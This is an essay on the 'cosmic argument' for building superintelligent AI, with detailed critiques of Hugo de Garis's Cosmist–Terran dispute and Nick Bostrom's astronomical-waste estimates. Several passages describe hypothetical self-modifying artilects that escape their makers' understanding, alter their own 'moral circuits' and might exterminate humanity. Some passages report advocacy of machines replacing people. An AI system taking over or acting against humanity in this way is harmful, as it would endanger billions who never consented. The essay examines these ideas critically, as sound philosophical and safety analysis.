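# The cosmic perspective as a guide to building artificial minds, and its critics

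## What the cosmic argument for building artificial minds says

The cosmic argument is any argument that the scale or future of the universe gives humanity a reason to build artificial minds, and that this reason outweighs ordinary human concerns. Some computer scientists who work on artificial minds defend it. Several of its premises come from philosophers, some of whom reject the conclusion that engineers should hurry.

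The argument concerns superintelligences, artificial minds far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. In January 2026 the legal paper *From Slaves to Synths?* still called superintelligence hypothetical. By November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, was writing that it "is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. But he also urged the industry to stop assuming that it is inevitable.

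If building artificial minds is not inevitable, people have to decide whether to do it, how soon, and who has the right to make those decisions. A delay gives safety researchers more time but postpones any benefits the machines would bring. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told CBS in November 2026 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies making these decisions. When the interviewer asked who had elected him, he answered "no one" (Townhall, *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?*, 2026). Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would let the pace be set by a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and answers to neither the companies nor national governments. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, launched a statement that goes further and calls for a ban until there is broad scientific consensus on safety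 and strong public support (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026).

The cosmic argument takes three forms. One appeals to the smallness of human life, another to how much value the future could hold, and the third to the direction in which nature is moving. An advocate may use all three together, but they depend on different premises and fail at different steps.

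### The argument from smallness

1. The universe is billions of years old and contains an enormous number of stars, while a human life lasts about 80 years.
2. Anything so small and brief beside the universe matters very little.
3. Human concerns, including the wish to survive, therefore matter very little.
4. Superintelligent machines could explore, understand and reshape the universe on a scale closer to its own, and so would matter more.
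5. Humanity therefore has a reason to build them that human concerns do not outweigh.

In *The Artilect War*, the computer scientist de Garis goes straight from the astronomy to the conclusion that human preoccupations "seem pathetic in comparison". Nobody disputes the astronomy, but the argument also depends on a doubtful inference from small to unimportant, which de Garis leaves the reader to make.

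Kahane (2013), in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, points out that if pain is bad because of what it feels like, it is exactly as bad in a tiny universe as in an infinite one. He still sees some basis for the sense of insignificance, because he takes a thing's significance to depend on how much attention it deserves given everything else of value in view. A tragedy that fills pages of a local newspaper may get a footnote in a history of the county and no mention in a history of the country. A wider view can therefore make a thing less significant, but only by bringing in other things that matter. Adding empty space and dead stars does not have this effect. Earth's inhabitants are the most significant thing there is if they are the only sentient life in the universe, and much less significant if life is common. Nobody yet knows which is true.

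The argument from size also applies to the machines. De Garis imagines machines as large as asteroids, but an asteroid is also tiny compared with an observable universe 93 billion light years across. If smallness makes human concerns trivial, it makes the machines' concerns trivial too, which leaves little reason to build them. An advocate can reply that the machines would matter because of what they could think, feel or achieve. That is a better argument, but it no longer relies on size, and humans already think, feel and achieve things.

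### The argument from quantity

A more careful advocate counts value instead of measuring size.

1. The reachable universe could support vastly more good lives, biological or artificial, than Earth does now.
2. Creating additional good lives makes the world better, whoever lives them.
3. People should choose the act with the highest expected value.
4. Building superintelligence raises the expected number of good lives, because it makes that large future more likely or brings it forward.
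5. People should therefore build it, even at serious cost to those alive now.

Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-ten chance of saving 100 lives, with nothing gained otherwise, has an expected value of ten lives saved. If the future at stake is large enough, a tiny change in probability can outweigh almost anything in the present. The philosopher Bostrom's most cautious estimate, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), is that each second of delay in settling the nearby galaxies loses over ten trillion potential lives.

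Those potential lives count only on the impersonal view, which is the claim in premise 2. On the person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on people who exist or will exist anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's summary of the contrast, that people favour "making people happy" but are neutral about "making happy people".

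Suppose, for example, that only ten people exist, each with 40 good years left. They can build a machine. If it works, each of the ten lives another 60 years from today, and 1,000 new people come into existence and live 60 years each. If it fails, everyone dies at once. The chance of failure is 50% today, and ten years of safety research would lower it to 10%.

| Choice | Expected years for the ten | Expected years for newcomers | Total |
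| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never build | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Build now | 300 | 30,000 | 30,300 |
| Wait ten years, then build | 550 | 54,000 | 54,550 |

(The 550 is 90% of 600 years, plus a 10% chance of the 100 years that the ten live through before the machine kills them.)

People with the person-affecting view and people with the impersonal view should both prefer to wait, but they disagree about whether building now is better than never building. The first group counts only the years for the ten and finds building now worse, while the second counts the total and finds it about 75 times better.

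Now suppose that nine of the ten are old and have only five years left, while the tenth is young enough to finish the machine alone. If the machine works in time, it still gives each of them 60 years. Waiting is now worth 100 expected years to the ten, and building at once is still worth 300, so the person-affecting view favours building at once. The impersonal total still favours waiting, by 54,100 to 30,300. Concern for living people can therefore lead to a more reckless choice than the cosmic view does.

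Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in 2003. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades, so a person who counts all possible lives should care far more about whether the large future arrives than about when. Such a person should therefore try to avoid existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of what the future could hold. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) gives examples besides extinction, such as an oppressive regime that permanently controls the world and keeps most future people in misery.

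This raises serious doubts about premise 4. A machine that might itself end humanity does not obviously raise the expected number of good lives. Whether it does depends on how dangerous it is and on what else might go wrong without it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reports that many longtermists, who make influencing the far future a key moral priority, regard AI as the leading source of existential risk this century. Yet these longtermists start from much the same premises about the future as advocates of building artificial minds.

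If only total wellbeing matters, as the impersonal premise holds, then a huge population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller one whose members flourish. Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion, but he also described a case that is a problem for the person-affecting view. A community uses up its natural resources, lives slightly better for two centuries, and leaves its distant descendants much worse off than the descendants of a thriftier community would have been. But the choice also changes who has children with whom, and when, so those particular descendants would not otherwise have existed. If their lives are still worth living, the choice was worse for none of them, yet most people think it was wrong. The impersonal view easily explains why, which is one reason to take the quantity form seriously even if its conclusion looks outlandish.

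### The argument from direction

1. Evolution, or physics more generally, leads towards ever higher intelligence.
2. Superintelligence is the next step.
3. People ought to help along whatever evolution or physics leads towards.
4. People therefore ought to help build superintelligence.

The computer scientist Sutton argues in *The future of AI* that if AI is the next major stage in the universe's development and is bound to come, people should welcome it with courage and pride. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the pseudonymous writer beff uses thermodynamics to argue for effective accelerationism, a movement to speed up technological growth. Beff claims that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more energy, and that intelligence helps them do so. Beff describes the movement's aim as following the "will of the universe".

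Premise 3 needs a defence even if the physics is right. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that writers on morals move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the change. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Ethics* applies the point to Herbert Spencer, who took evolution to be moral progress and concluded that society should not aid the weak. Even if natural selection favours the fittest, his conclusion about whom to help does not follow without the further premise that fitness is morally good.

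The biologist Huxley made the same complaint in *Evolution and Ethics* in 1894: "The thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist." He also noted that "fittest" sounds like "best" but means only best suited to the conditions. If the climate grew cold enough, he wrote, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. By the same reasoning, machines that outcompeted humans in a market or a war would show only that they were suited to markets or wars, which would leave open whether their success was good.

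An advocate can fill the gap by saying outright that more intelligence, or more conscious life, is good. beff comes close to this in calling life and intelligence a "very special state of matter" that people should maintain and spread. But the argument then depends on that value claim, and thermodynamics helps at most to estimate how likely the project is to succeed. The argument becomes the quantity form with intelligence in place of good lives.

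The appeal to inevitability is also odd because, if superintelligence will come whatever anyone does, people can only decide how to feel about it and how to prepare, not whether to build it. Sutton seems partly to accept this. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with Patel, he says that succession to AI or to augmented humans is inevitable, and that people can choose whether to celebrate the machines as their offspring or be horrified by them.

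### Building, hurrying and being replaced

Advocates have used cosmic reasoning to support building superintelligence at all, building it fast, and accepting that machines will replace humanity. A person can accept one of these claims while rejecting the others.

Bostrom's 2003 paper separates the first two, since he wants the vast future but denies that it calls for speed. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues for building superintelligence reasonably soon, based on the interests of people who already exist and without any cosmic premise. Replacing those people would defeat the purpose, because the hoped-for benefit is that they live longer. Wang thinks the industry can build a technology that leaves all humans with more agency, and rejects any "handover" of society to AI.

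A person can also accept replacement in principle but oppose building anything now. Greaves holds that replacing *Homo sapiens* with some other kind of being need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the successors were intelligent and sentient, or went on to create many beings with good lives. Someone could agree and still object that nobody knows how to make or recognise such a successor. The manner of replacement also matters a great deal to anyone with person-affecting sympathies. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that some people who are open to AI succeeding humanity explicitly oppose human torment and destruction, and Sutton wants any change to be voluntary.

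In practice the claims may be harder to separate. In *Being Against Handoverism* (December 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argues that every plan he knows of for building superintelligence either lets AIs take charge or is at least as likely to end badly, so avoiding a handover means not building it. If he is right, a person can consistently want superintelligence without machine rule but has no plan for getting it. Whether he is right is a question of engineering and politics, which facts about the size of the universe can't settle. A good reason to build also doesn't show that the people it convinces may go ahead without asking anyone else.

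Critics of the cosmic argument have two main objections. The first is that acting on it would impose a grave risk, possibly of extinction, on billions of people who never agreed to that risk. The second is that the argument gives almost no weight to the lives and troubles of people alive now, because it weighs them against the whole future.

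## Hugo de Garis and the dispute between Cosmists and Terrans

Hugo de Garis, a computer scientist who spent much of his career trying to build artificial brains, made the cosmic argument at book length and then wrote a chapter presenting the case of the people who would want to stop him. He feared that if he succeeded, everyone might be killed.

He evolved the circuits for these brains instead of designing them, a method he called evolutionary engineering. A program made random changes to small neural networks (circuits loosely modelled on brain cells), tested how well each one did a task, kept the best and repeated the process. He usually did not try to find out how the winning circuits worked. De Garis (2001), in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, described a planned brain of nearly 100 million artificial neurons at Starlab, a laboratory in Brussels, compared with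 roughly 100 billion neurons in a human brain. By 2008 he was at Xiamen University in China, directing a four-year project with a budget of 3 million yuan to build a brain from 15,000 evolved modules. He retired in 2010 and took up advanced mathematics and physics, according to Danaylov's *Hugo de Garis on AI* (2012).

De Garis's account of the dispute predates most of this work. In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), he asked whether humanity might have a moral duty to begin the next major phase of evolution, which would make refusing a "crime" on a cosmic scale. He expanded the idea into a long draft in 2001, published it as a book, *The Artilect War*, in 2005, and summarised it for a conference in 2008.

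An artilect, short for "artificial intellect", is a godlike superintelligence, trillions of trillions of times above the human level. Under the 1990 paper's definition, a machine that stays obedient is not an artilect, however clever it is, because an artilect can rebuild itself. Cosmists want to build artilects, Terrans (from the Latin for earth) want to prevent this, and Cyborgs want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains. De Garis admits that "Cosmist" and "Terran" are loaded names, and that he chose them because he is a Cosmist.

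Some Cyborgs hope to avoid the dispute by having all of humanity turn itself into artilects, which would leave no humans to threaten. De Garis thinks this is naive, because people would change at different speeds and many would refuse to change at all. He also doubts that much of the original person would remain. He estimates that if a few cubic centimetres of atomic-scale circuitry were added to a brain, the brain would supply only about a trillionth of a trillionth of the total processing. He writes that his old self would drown in such a mind, so he might as well build an artilect from scratch and think of it as his child.

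### The Big Picture argument

De Garis gives six arguments for Cosmism and thinks the Big Picture argument is the strongest. (Two of the others, economic and military momentum, are really predictions. They give reasons to expect that people will build artilects, which is no reason to want them to.)

The 2001 draft sets out the argument more fully than the conference paper. It starts from the same contrast between a brief human life and an old, enormous universe, beside which, de Garis writes, "we are nothing". Physics and chemistry work the same way everywhere, so he takes it as almost certain that a "zillion" other species have evolved, built artilects and given way to them. If humanity died out too, he thinks the universe "wouldn't give a damn". In his view, humans cannot take part in this larger history because they die too soon, can't easily leave the Earth and are not clever enough to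 understand most of the universe. An artilect could live for billions of years, travel through space and make discoveries no human could follow, so by building artilects, Cosmists would allow humanity's offspring to take part.

De Garis adds that more intelligent people will probably lean towards Cosmism. He bases this on having met many university graduates in youth hostels, but allows that he may be wrong.

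Nobody has any evidence for the other civilisations. De Garis suggests that they ignore humans as humans ignore moss, and that humans are too stupid to notice them. That would explain the lack of evidence, but it is also possible that the galaxy has no other civilisations.

The premise also weakens his case somewhat. If countless artilects already exist, one more adds almost nothing to the cosmic total, and declining to build it would be a very small crime. If none exist, humans may be the most significant thing there is, which Kahane thinks would make averting disaster more urgent. De Garis could answer that each artilect is valuable in itself, however many others exist, but the same argument applies to human lives.

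Much the same is true of the universe's indifference, which extends to artilects as well as people. Kahane, in *Is the Universe Indifferent?*, points out that a universe is not the kind of thing that could care, so saying that it doesn't care about people is, taken literally, barely informative. He thinks that people who complain of an indifferent universe mean that terrible suffering happens and the laws of nature operate regardless of it. But that complaint presupposes that human suffering matters, which the Big Picture argument is meant to make us doubt.

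*Why the indifference of the universe is irrelevant to life's meaning* distinguishes indifference as lack of concern from indifference as having no preference between alternatives. A universe that is indifferent in the second sense has no preference about what people do, including whether they build artilects. So when de Garis calls building them the "destiny" of the human species, he can only be expressing his own wish.

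### Ten to the thirty lives a second

De Garis supports the claim that artilects would be superior with a calculation.

- A human brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses (the connections between nerve cells), each handling about 10 bits a second. That makes 10¹⁶ operations a second.
- A life of 80 years lasts about 2.5 billion seconds, so a brain performs some 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in a lifetime.
- An asteroid-sized artilect has 10⁴⁰ atoms, stores one bit on each, and can flip each bit 10¹⁵ times a second. That makes 10⁵⁵ operations a second.
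- Dividing 10⁵⁵ by 2.5 × 10²⁵ gives 4 × 10²⁹, which he rounds to 10³⁰ human lives in every second.

In 2008 de Garis gave the asteroid a speed of only 10⁵², which would make the answer a thousand times smaller but would not affect his argument.

The arithmetic is fine, but it only counts bit flips, and a "life" here is just a large number of them. The 2008 paper contains a good counterexample. De Garis notes in it that the best supercomputers were already close to the brain's 10¹⁶ operations a second but were far from intelligent. By the same calculation, such a supercomputer gets through about one human life every 80 years, though nobody thinks it actually lives one.

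De Garis concedes that speed and size don't automatically amount to intelligence. Yet in the same essay he writes that the first true artilect would be "worth" (his quotation marks) a trillion trillion trillion human beings. He never explains how he arrived at this number, which is a thousandth of the ratio of processing speeds he has just calculated. To infer worth from speed, he would have to show that the machine was conscious, or mattered for some other reason, and that its value grew in proportion to its speed. Hardly anyone believes that a person's value grows this way, since someone whose brain was made to run twice as fast would not count as two people.

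Hardware has also advanced more slowly than de Garis forecast. He expected Moore's law, the doubling of the number of components on a chip every year or two, to bring storage of one bit per atom by about 2020, so that a handheld device would hold 10²⁴ bits. Physicists at IBM did store a bit on a single atom in 2017, but they needed a laboratory microscope, and the company said that ordinary hard disks used about 100,000 atoms per bit. The largest hard disks of 2020 held around 20 terabytes, or 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, so his forecast for a handheld device was too high by a factor of about six billion.

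A missed date doesn't refute the Cosmists, because what they predict could still happen later. But AI systems have become much more capable since 2001 on hardware that falls far short of one bit per atom, which is one more reason to doubt that counting atoms is a way to measure a mind.

### From small to unimportant

In his 1971 essay *The Absurd*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel asked why a life that is absurd at seventy years would be any less absurd if it lasted forever. He also asked why people who are absurd at their present size would be any less absurd if they filled the universe. Both questions also apply to an immortal machine the size of an asteroid.

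Nagel thought the sense of absurdity arises instead because people take their lives seriously but can also step back and see that everything they take seriously is open to doubt. A mouse can't do this, but an artilect presumably could do it better than any human, so on Nagel's account the Cosmists would be building something with even more reason to find its existence absurd. Landau, in *Can Lives Be Seen as Meaningful Within the Cosmic Context?*, rejects Nagel's claim that no standards are available from a cosmic perspective, and argues that a life need not look meaningless against the vastness of space and time.

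A Cosmist might still say that importance on a cosmic scale requires cosmic power. De Garis needs a view like this, and two philosophers, Benatar and Hughes, have defended something close to it. They hold that a thing is important on a given scale only if it has a significant causal effect on that scale. Humans affect almost nothing beyond the Earth, so on this view they have no cosmic importance, whereas artilects that roamed and rearranged the galaxy might have a good deal.

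Kahane, in *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact*, replies with the example of a device that can change the orbits of planets in distant galaxies where nothing lives or ever could. Its owner would have immense power, but no reason to send any planet one way rather than another. Playing with the device might be fun, but it would not make anyone important. Power matters when it makes something better or worse. It is easy to confuse power with importance because making a bigger difference usually takes more power. Even on Earth, control over a larger area does not always bring more importance. Alaska is far bigger than New York City, but the city's mayor is more important than Alaska's governor.

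This seems right, and it removes much of the Big Picture argument's appeal. De Garis wants artilects to understand the cosmos, travel through it and manipulate it. Understanding may well be worth having for its own sake, but travel and manipulation are only as valuable as their results.

In the 2001 draft, de Garis imagines a hologram of a spiral galaxy that fills a living room. The viewer zooms in past millions of stars and a gas giant to a small blue planet, and is disappointed to find that it is the Earth. The zoom continues to a city park where a young couple are having a picnic, then into the man's hand, his skin cells and finally a quark. De Garis hopes that images like this will teach people how insignificant their lives are. But the example unintentionally supports Kahane's point, because for all anyone knows, the picnic is the only thing in the sequence that matters.

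Elson (2025), in *The size of the universe against robust realism*, argues that the universe's size weakens the case for robust realism, the theory that there are facts about value which do not reduce to facts of any other kind. Daily Nous' *Does the Size of the Universe Matter to Whether Anything Objectively Matters?* explains that the theory gains support by accounting for people's judgements about value. Those judgements are a tiny part of all there is to explain, and they would be a larger part in a smaller universe, so the theory gets less support in this one. A commenter there objected that adding distance doesn't obviously add evidence, and Elson replied that this was a major potential line of disagreement. Even if Elson is right, the argument doesn't help Cosmists, since the doubt would apply to the value of artilects as much as to the value of people.

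### If greater minds matter more

The best way to repair the argument is to base it on what artilects could think and feel, since a being that could think and feel far more than a human might also matter more.

Most people already believe something like this about animals. Kahane observes that even philosophers who think only sentience (the capacity to feel) matters nearly always add that human intelligence makes possible much greater well-being than other animals can have. He also grants that, from a cosmic point of view, it's good that beings like us exist but not especially important that they be human, and that others might have done as well or much better. So a person can reach the Cosmists' ranking of minds from respectable premises.

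That route does depend on consciousness, or on something equally important that a machine could have. De Garis is open to the physicist Roger Penrose's view that a conscious machine would take more than computing power. He answers that nature builds conscious beings out of molecules, so engineers could eventually copy the way an embryo grows a brain. Perhaps they could, but that would show only that some artificial being can be conscious, not that the asteroid is.

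De Garis's description of artilects is a bigger problem for the repair than Penrose is. He warns that artilects might see people the way people see mosquitoes, and might kill everyone for no reason at all. A mind that did this might know more physics than all of humanity, but it is hard to see why it would be a better mind, or why its existence would be worth the loss of ours. Daniel Faggella later centred his own proposal on the question of which minds would deserve to succeed us.

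Even if a being would have great value, that does not give anyone permission to endanger other people to create it. Suppose a couple knew that their next child would be a genius who lived for three hundred happy years. They would still have no right to risk the life of their neighbours' child to have their own.

### The Terran reply

De Garis calls this kind of complaint the "Cosmist Inconsideration" argument, and his imaginary Terrans make it in a rage. They argue that Cosmists may risk their own lives on artilects, but that artilects that turned on their makers could also kill everyone else, including billions of people who wanted nothing to do with the project. This argument doesn't depend on how much artilects are worth, so proving that they would be magnificent doesn't answer it.

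To move the risk away from Earth, de Garis suggested in 1990 that spacecraft might carry whole populations of Cosmist scientists to a distant planet, where they could build their machines and "suffer the consequences". He saw immediately that the artilects might come back. In the 2001 draft, the Terrans conclude that no distance is safe and threaten to destroy any colony that declares independence.

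A Cosmist can also point out that societies routinely impose risks without everyone's agreement, as when aircraft fly over the houses of people who never fly. But the risk from aircraft is tiny, engineers can measure it, and the people underneath can vote for stricter rules or collect compensation. The comparison would help Cosmists only if they could show that the risk from artilects was also very small.

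De Garis thinks that engineers won't be able to predict how artilects will behave. A human brain has a quadrillion connections, and he believes that nobody will ever design anything so complicated by hand. In his view, engineers will have to evolve artilects, as he evolved circuits in his laboratory, and so won't understand what they have made. An artilect that behaved well at first might also change, because it would experiment on its own structure. De Garis warned in 1990 that these experiments might alter its "moral circuits". For the same reason, he dismissed Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the science-fiction rules that keep robots friendly to humans, as unsuitable for machines that alter themselves at random. Makers could test early models in the factory, but the Terrans reply that testing a machine at or above the human level could itself cause a disaster.

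This is a strong argument, although the Terrans overstate its conclusion. A risk that nobody can calculate might be small as well as large. The Terrans of the draft will accept only a risk of zero, and hardly any technology could meet that standard. But the Cosmists propose taking the risk, and they can't call it acceptable if they can't calculate it. The argument would also be weaker if engineers learned to understand what they build. So far it has held up better than the forecast about atoms. Today's AI developers mostly train neural networks by different methods from de Garis's, but like him they don't design the inner workings by hand.

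Another Terran argument is much weaker. De Garis writes that people have an evolved fear of unfamiliar creatures, and that if billions live in fear of artilects, their lives are worse whether or not the fear is well founded. By that standard, any sufficiently common prejudice would justify a ban. He partly recognizes this, since he calls the argument irrational and suggests that the same instinct may play a part in racism.

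De Garis's Terrans are ready to kill the Cosmists and claim self-defence, comparing themselves to a householder who shoots a murderous burglar. But the burglar, unlike the Cosmists, has already started killing. A right to stop engineers from running a dangerous experiment also doesn't obviously include a right to kill everyone who agrees with them.

### Votes, nightmares and a forecast of war

After his talks, de Garis asked audiences whether they thought humanity should build artilects, despite the risk that these might decide to wipe humanity out. He had expected about one in ten to say yes, but the first vote split evenly. He wondered whether people were answering at random because the subject was so new to them, so he changed the talk to dwell on the horrors. The share saying yes still stayed between 40 and 60 per cent.

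These votes are weak evidence of what people in general want. The audiences had chosen to hear a lecture about godlike machines, and the lecturer was a Cosmist. He doesn't say how many people voted or how often he asked. His question didn't specify the size of the extinction risk, so one listener could have imagined one chance in a million and another one in two. Pollsters have since asked representative samples about superintelligence. In any case, if half of people voted for the project, the other half would still not have consented to it.

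De Garis took the even split to show that individuals are themselves torn between the two sides. He may be right, since many people told him so after the talks, though an audience whose members were all certain could also split evenly. But he also treats the split as a sign that the conflict will be more bitter, which is hard to reconcile with his reading. If most people feel drawn to both sides, they seem more likely to compromise than to fight.

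He nonetheless forecasts an "artilect war" late in this century that will kill billions of people. He gets this number by extending a curve of deaths in major wars, from one million in the Napoleonic wars to 20 million in the First World War and 50 to 100 million in the Second, but three data points are a poor basis for the prediction. His reasoning about timing is stronger. Terrans would have to strike before the machines became too powerful to defeat, and Cosmists, knowing this, would arm themselves first.

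De Garis was as divided as his audiences. In the draft he describes lying awake in awe at what artilects could do, then waking hours later in a sweat from a recurring nightmare in which they kill his descendants. He attributes this to a conflict between his head, which is Cosmist, and his heart. That seems too kind to Cosmism, because his case for it keeps returning to religious awe, glossy photographs of galaxies and the wish to leave something behind after his death, while the argument about unpredictable circuits supports the Terrans.

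If forced to choose, de Garis would have considered the extinction of humanity a lesser tragedy than the failure to create artilects, a view he called monstrous "in human terms". Yet in the same essay he said that a true Cosmist would keep quiet and get on with the work, and that he was raising the alarm so that humanity could still stop the artilects if it chose. He did not think it should stop yet, because brain-like computers would be too useful to give up during the next thirty years or so. He expected the economic and military pressure behind them to grow until artilects were probably inevitable, so anyone who wanted to stop them would have had to act long before the danger was plain.

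## Nick Bostrom's estimate of the lives lost by delay

De Garis wrote that refusing to build artilects might be a crime on a cosmic scale, but he never worked out how large the loss would be. Bostrom tried to estimate the loss in lives in "Astronomical Waste", a paper in the philosophy journal *Utilitas*. He starts by observing that stars give off light and heat that nobody uses, and that an advanced civilisation could use this energy to support people with good lives. Every year of delay is therefore a year of such lives that never happen.

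### The two estimates

The first estimate counts simulated people, whose minds would run as programs on enormous computers.

- The Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars.
- A planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform about 10⁴² operations a second. That makes 10⁵⁵ operations a second for the whole supercluster.
- A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations a second, or fewer. Dividing 10⁵⁵ by 10¹⁷ gives 10³⁸ minds running at once.
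- If a life lasts a century, that is 10³⁸ lives per century of delay. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives a second, which Bostrom rounds up to 10²⁹.

Bostrom's second and most cautious estimate leaves out the computers and counts only biological humans. If ten billion (10¹⁰) of them could live around an average star, the supercluster could hold 10²³, and each second of delay would lose over ten trillion (10¹³) lives.

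Bostrom also mentions a much higher estimate by Milan Ćirković, of 10⁴⁶ lives per century, but sets it aside. Ćirković's estimate assumes that a civilisation could use all the energy now going to waste, which no known technology comes close to doing. *Forecast for the Next Eon* makes a similar calculation and adds that the number shrinks in proportion if only part of the supercluster can be settled.

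The supercluster's 10⁵⁵ operations a second is exactly the speed that de Garis gave to a single asteroid-sized artilect. Bostrom needs ten trillion stars to reach it, so the exponents in these estimates don't deserve much trust. He says himself that the exact numbers don't matter as long as they are huge, and his argument doesn't need them to be even that large.

### From haste to safety

Bostrom sets out in full, and then rejects, the argument that anyone who wants to do the most good should work on speeding up technology. On the lower estimate, if faster technology let people settle the supercluster just one second sooner, more than ten trillion extra people would get to live. No charity can match that, so the conclusion seems to follow.

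He rejects it because people might never settle the supercluster at all. He states the resulting trade-off without deriving it, but the algebra is short. Let T be the length of the settled future in years, and P the probability that humanity gets there. If every year of that future is equally valuable, its expected value is proportional to P × T. Now suppose that a delay of D years would raise the probability by one percentage point. The delay breaks even when

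(P + 0.01) × (T − D) = P × T, which gives D = 0.01 × T / (P + 0.01).

The new probability, P + 0.01, cannot be more than 1, so D is always at least 1% of T. Galaxies last for billions of years, but even if T is only one billion years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth at least 10 million years of delay. If humanity's chances were 50% to begin with, it is worth nearly 20 million.

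The number of lives per second cancels out because it multiplies both sides equally, so the answer would be the same if each star could support ten people instead of ten billion. The answer depends only on how long the delay is compared with the future that follows it.

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on Bostrom's idea reaches the same result with a different argument. The universe is roughly ten billion years old and changes slowly, so a year's delay should reduce what people could eventually achieve by no more than about one part in ten billion. By this estimate, a decade of delay loses about a billionth of the total, while a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe loses a thousandth of it in expectation, a million times more. Some of the loss from delay is permanent because the expansion of space carries about three galaxies a year out of reach, but about 20 billion remain reachable.

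The loss from delay might be even smaller than this. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) proposes that a very large civilisation would put off most of its activity until the far future, when computation could be vastly more efficient. If so, most of the value comes then, and the first task is to survive that long.

The entry also notes that writers now often use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss if humanity never expands into space, although Bostrom coined it for the loss from expanding late. His figure of ten trillion lives a second therefore measures the loss from delay, not from extinction, though he reasons that extinction is the greater concern.

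### What the argument assumes

Bostrom concludes that delay loses an astronomical amount of value and that reducing existential risk matters far more than speed. These conclusions depend on slightly different assumptions.

| Assumption | If it is false, the loss from delay | If it is false, the priority of safety over speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value adds up across lives | May become small | Usually survives |
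| Later lives count as much as earlier ones | Becomes far smaller | Becomes much weaker |
| Simulated lives count | Falls from 10²⁹ to 10¹³ lives a second | Survives |
| People can settle space | Disappears, for the most part | Survives if humanity can last on Earth |
| Future lives are worth living | Becomes a gain | Reverses |

The first assumption can be weaker than it looks, because Bostrom needs only some significant part of value to add up across lives. If value instead levels off, so that lives beyond the first trillion good ones add nothing, then a late start loses no value, because a surviving civilisation still reaches its trillion. Early extinction still loses most of the value, so the case for putting safety before speed is even stronger. But it no longer follows that safety outranks everything else people care about, because the stakes are no longer astronomical. *Non-Additive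 Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) finds that the stakes can remain astronomical even without simple addition, if there is also a vast background population whose lives our choices don't affect.

Discounting weakens the argument more. Bostrom says the argument can accommodate some discounting of future goods, but the ten-million-year claim holds only if the discount rate is very low. Suppose people count each year's well-being as 1% less important than the year before, and that survival is otherwise nearly certain. A year's delay then loses 1% of the future's value, as does one percentage point of risk, so reducing risk by that much justifies waiting one year rather than ten million. Justifying a ten-million-year wait would require a discount rate of about a billionth a year.

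In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives good reasons not to discount in this way. Economists discount money partly because future people will probably be richer and so benefit less from each dollar, but that is no reason to discount well-being itself. People may be impatient for their own benefits, but in experiments they are roughly indifferent to when someone else receives a benefit.

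A planner who discounts the future may still favour caution. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models such a planner weighing faster growth from AI against a rising risk of extinction. Unless the planner's aversion to risk is low, the planner accepts very little extinction risk, however fast the economy would grow. Extra consumption is worth less and less as people get richer, so no amount of it makes up for a serious chance of extinction.

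The trade-off is the same whether or not simulated people count, because the biological estimate also leads to ten million years. But whether they count greatly affects which outcomes would be a loss. Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe concerns "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include machines. If machines replaced humanity and had good lives, that need not be a catastrophe, as Greaves also holds. If they felt nothing, the future would lose nearly all of the value Bostrom is counting, however many galaxies they settled.

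Even if people can never settle space, they still have time to wait. Ord notes that the Earth will remain habitable for about another billion years. If humanity lasted that long at home, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would still be worth a delay of ten million years, with about 10¹⁷ lives at stake if ten billion people lived in each century. If humanity lasted only a million years, which is typical for a species, the acceptable delay would fall to 10,000 years, still far longer than any pause in AI development under serious discussion.

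Bostrom adds in a footnote that other civilisations may reach parts of a larger region first. If de Garis were right about his "zillion" other species, much of the apparent waste would not be waste, because those species would be using the stars.

The last assumption is that the lives would be good. Bostrom calls this a weak assumption, since most people think that even present lives are worth living, and a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could presumably manage at least that. This is plausible for settlers who run their own affairs. It is less obvious for simulated minds, because whoever owned the computers could treat those minds however they liked. If most future lives were bad, delay would prevent some of them, and humanity's survival would be a disaster. Otherwise, improving the quality of the future can be as valuable as making survival more likely. Ord shows that making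 every future moment 1% better is worth exactly as much as multiplying the probability of survival by 1.01.

### People who die while they wait

The argument so far takes the point of view of a total utilitarian, who holds the impersonal view. Bostrom then asks what a person-affecting utilitarian should do, and his answer is less clear-cut.

Bostrom first supposes that no one alive today will live to enjoy the resources of space. Extinction would then be bad because it would cut short existing lives, by an average of perhaps 40 years for each of the six billion people alive in 2003. The total loss of 240 billion years of life would be terrible, but he puts it in the same broad range as world poverty, hunger and disease. Reducing existential risk would then be one very important cause among several.

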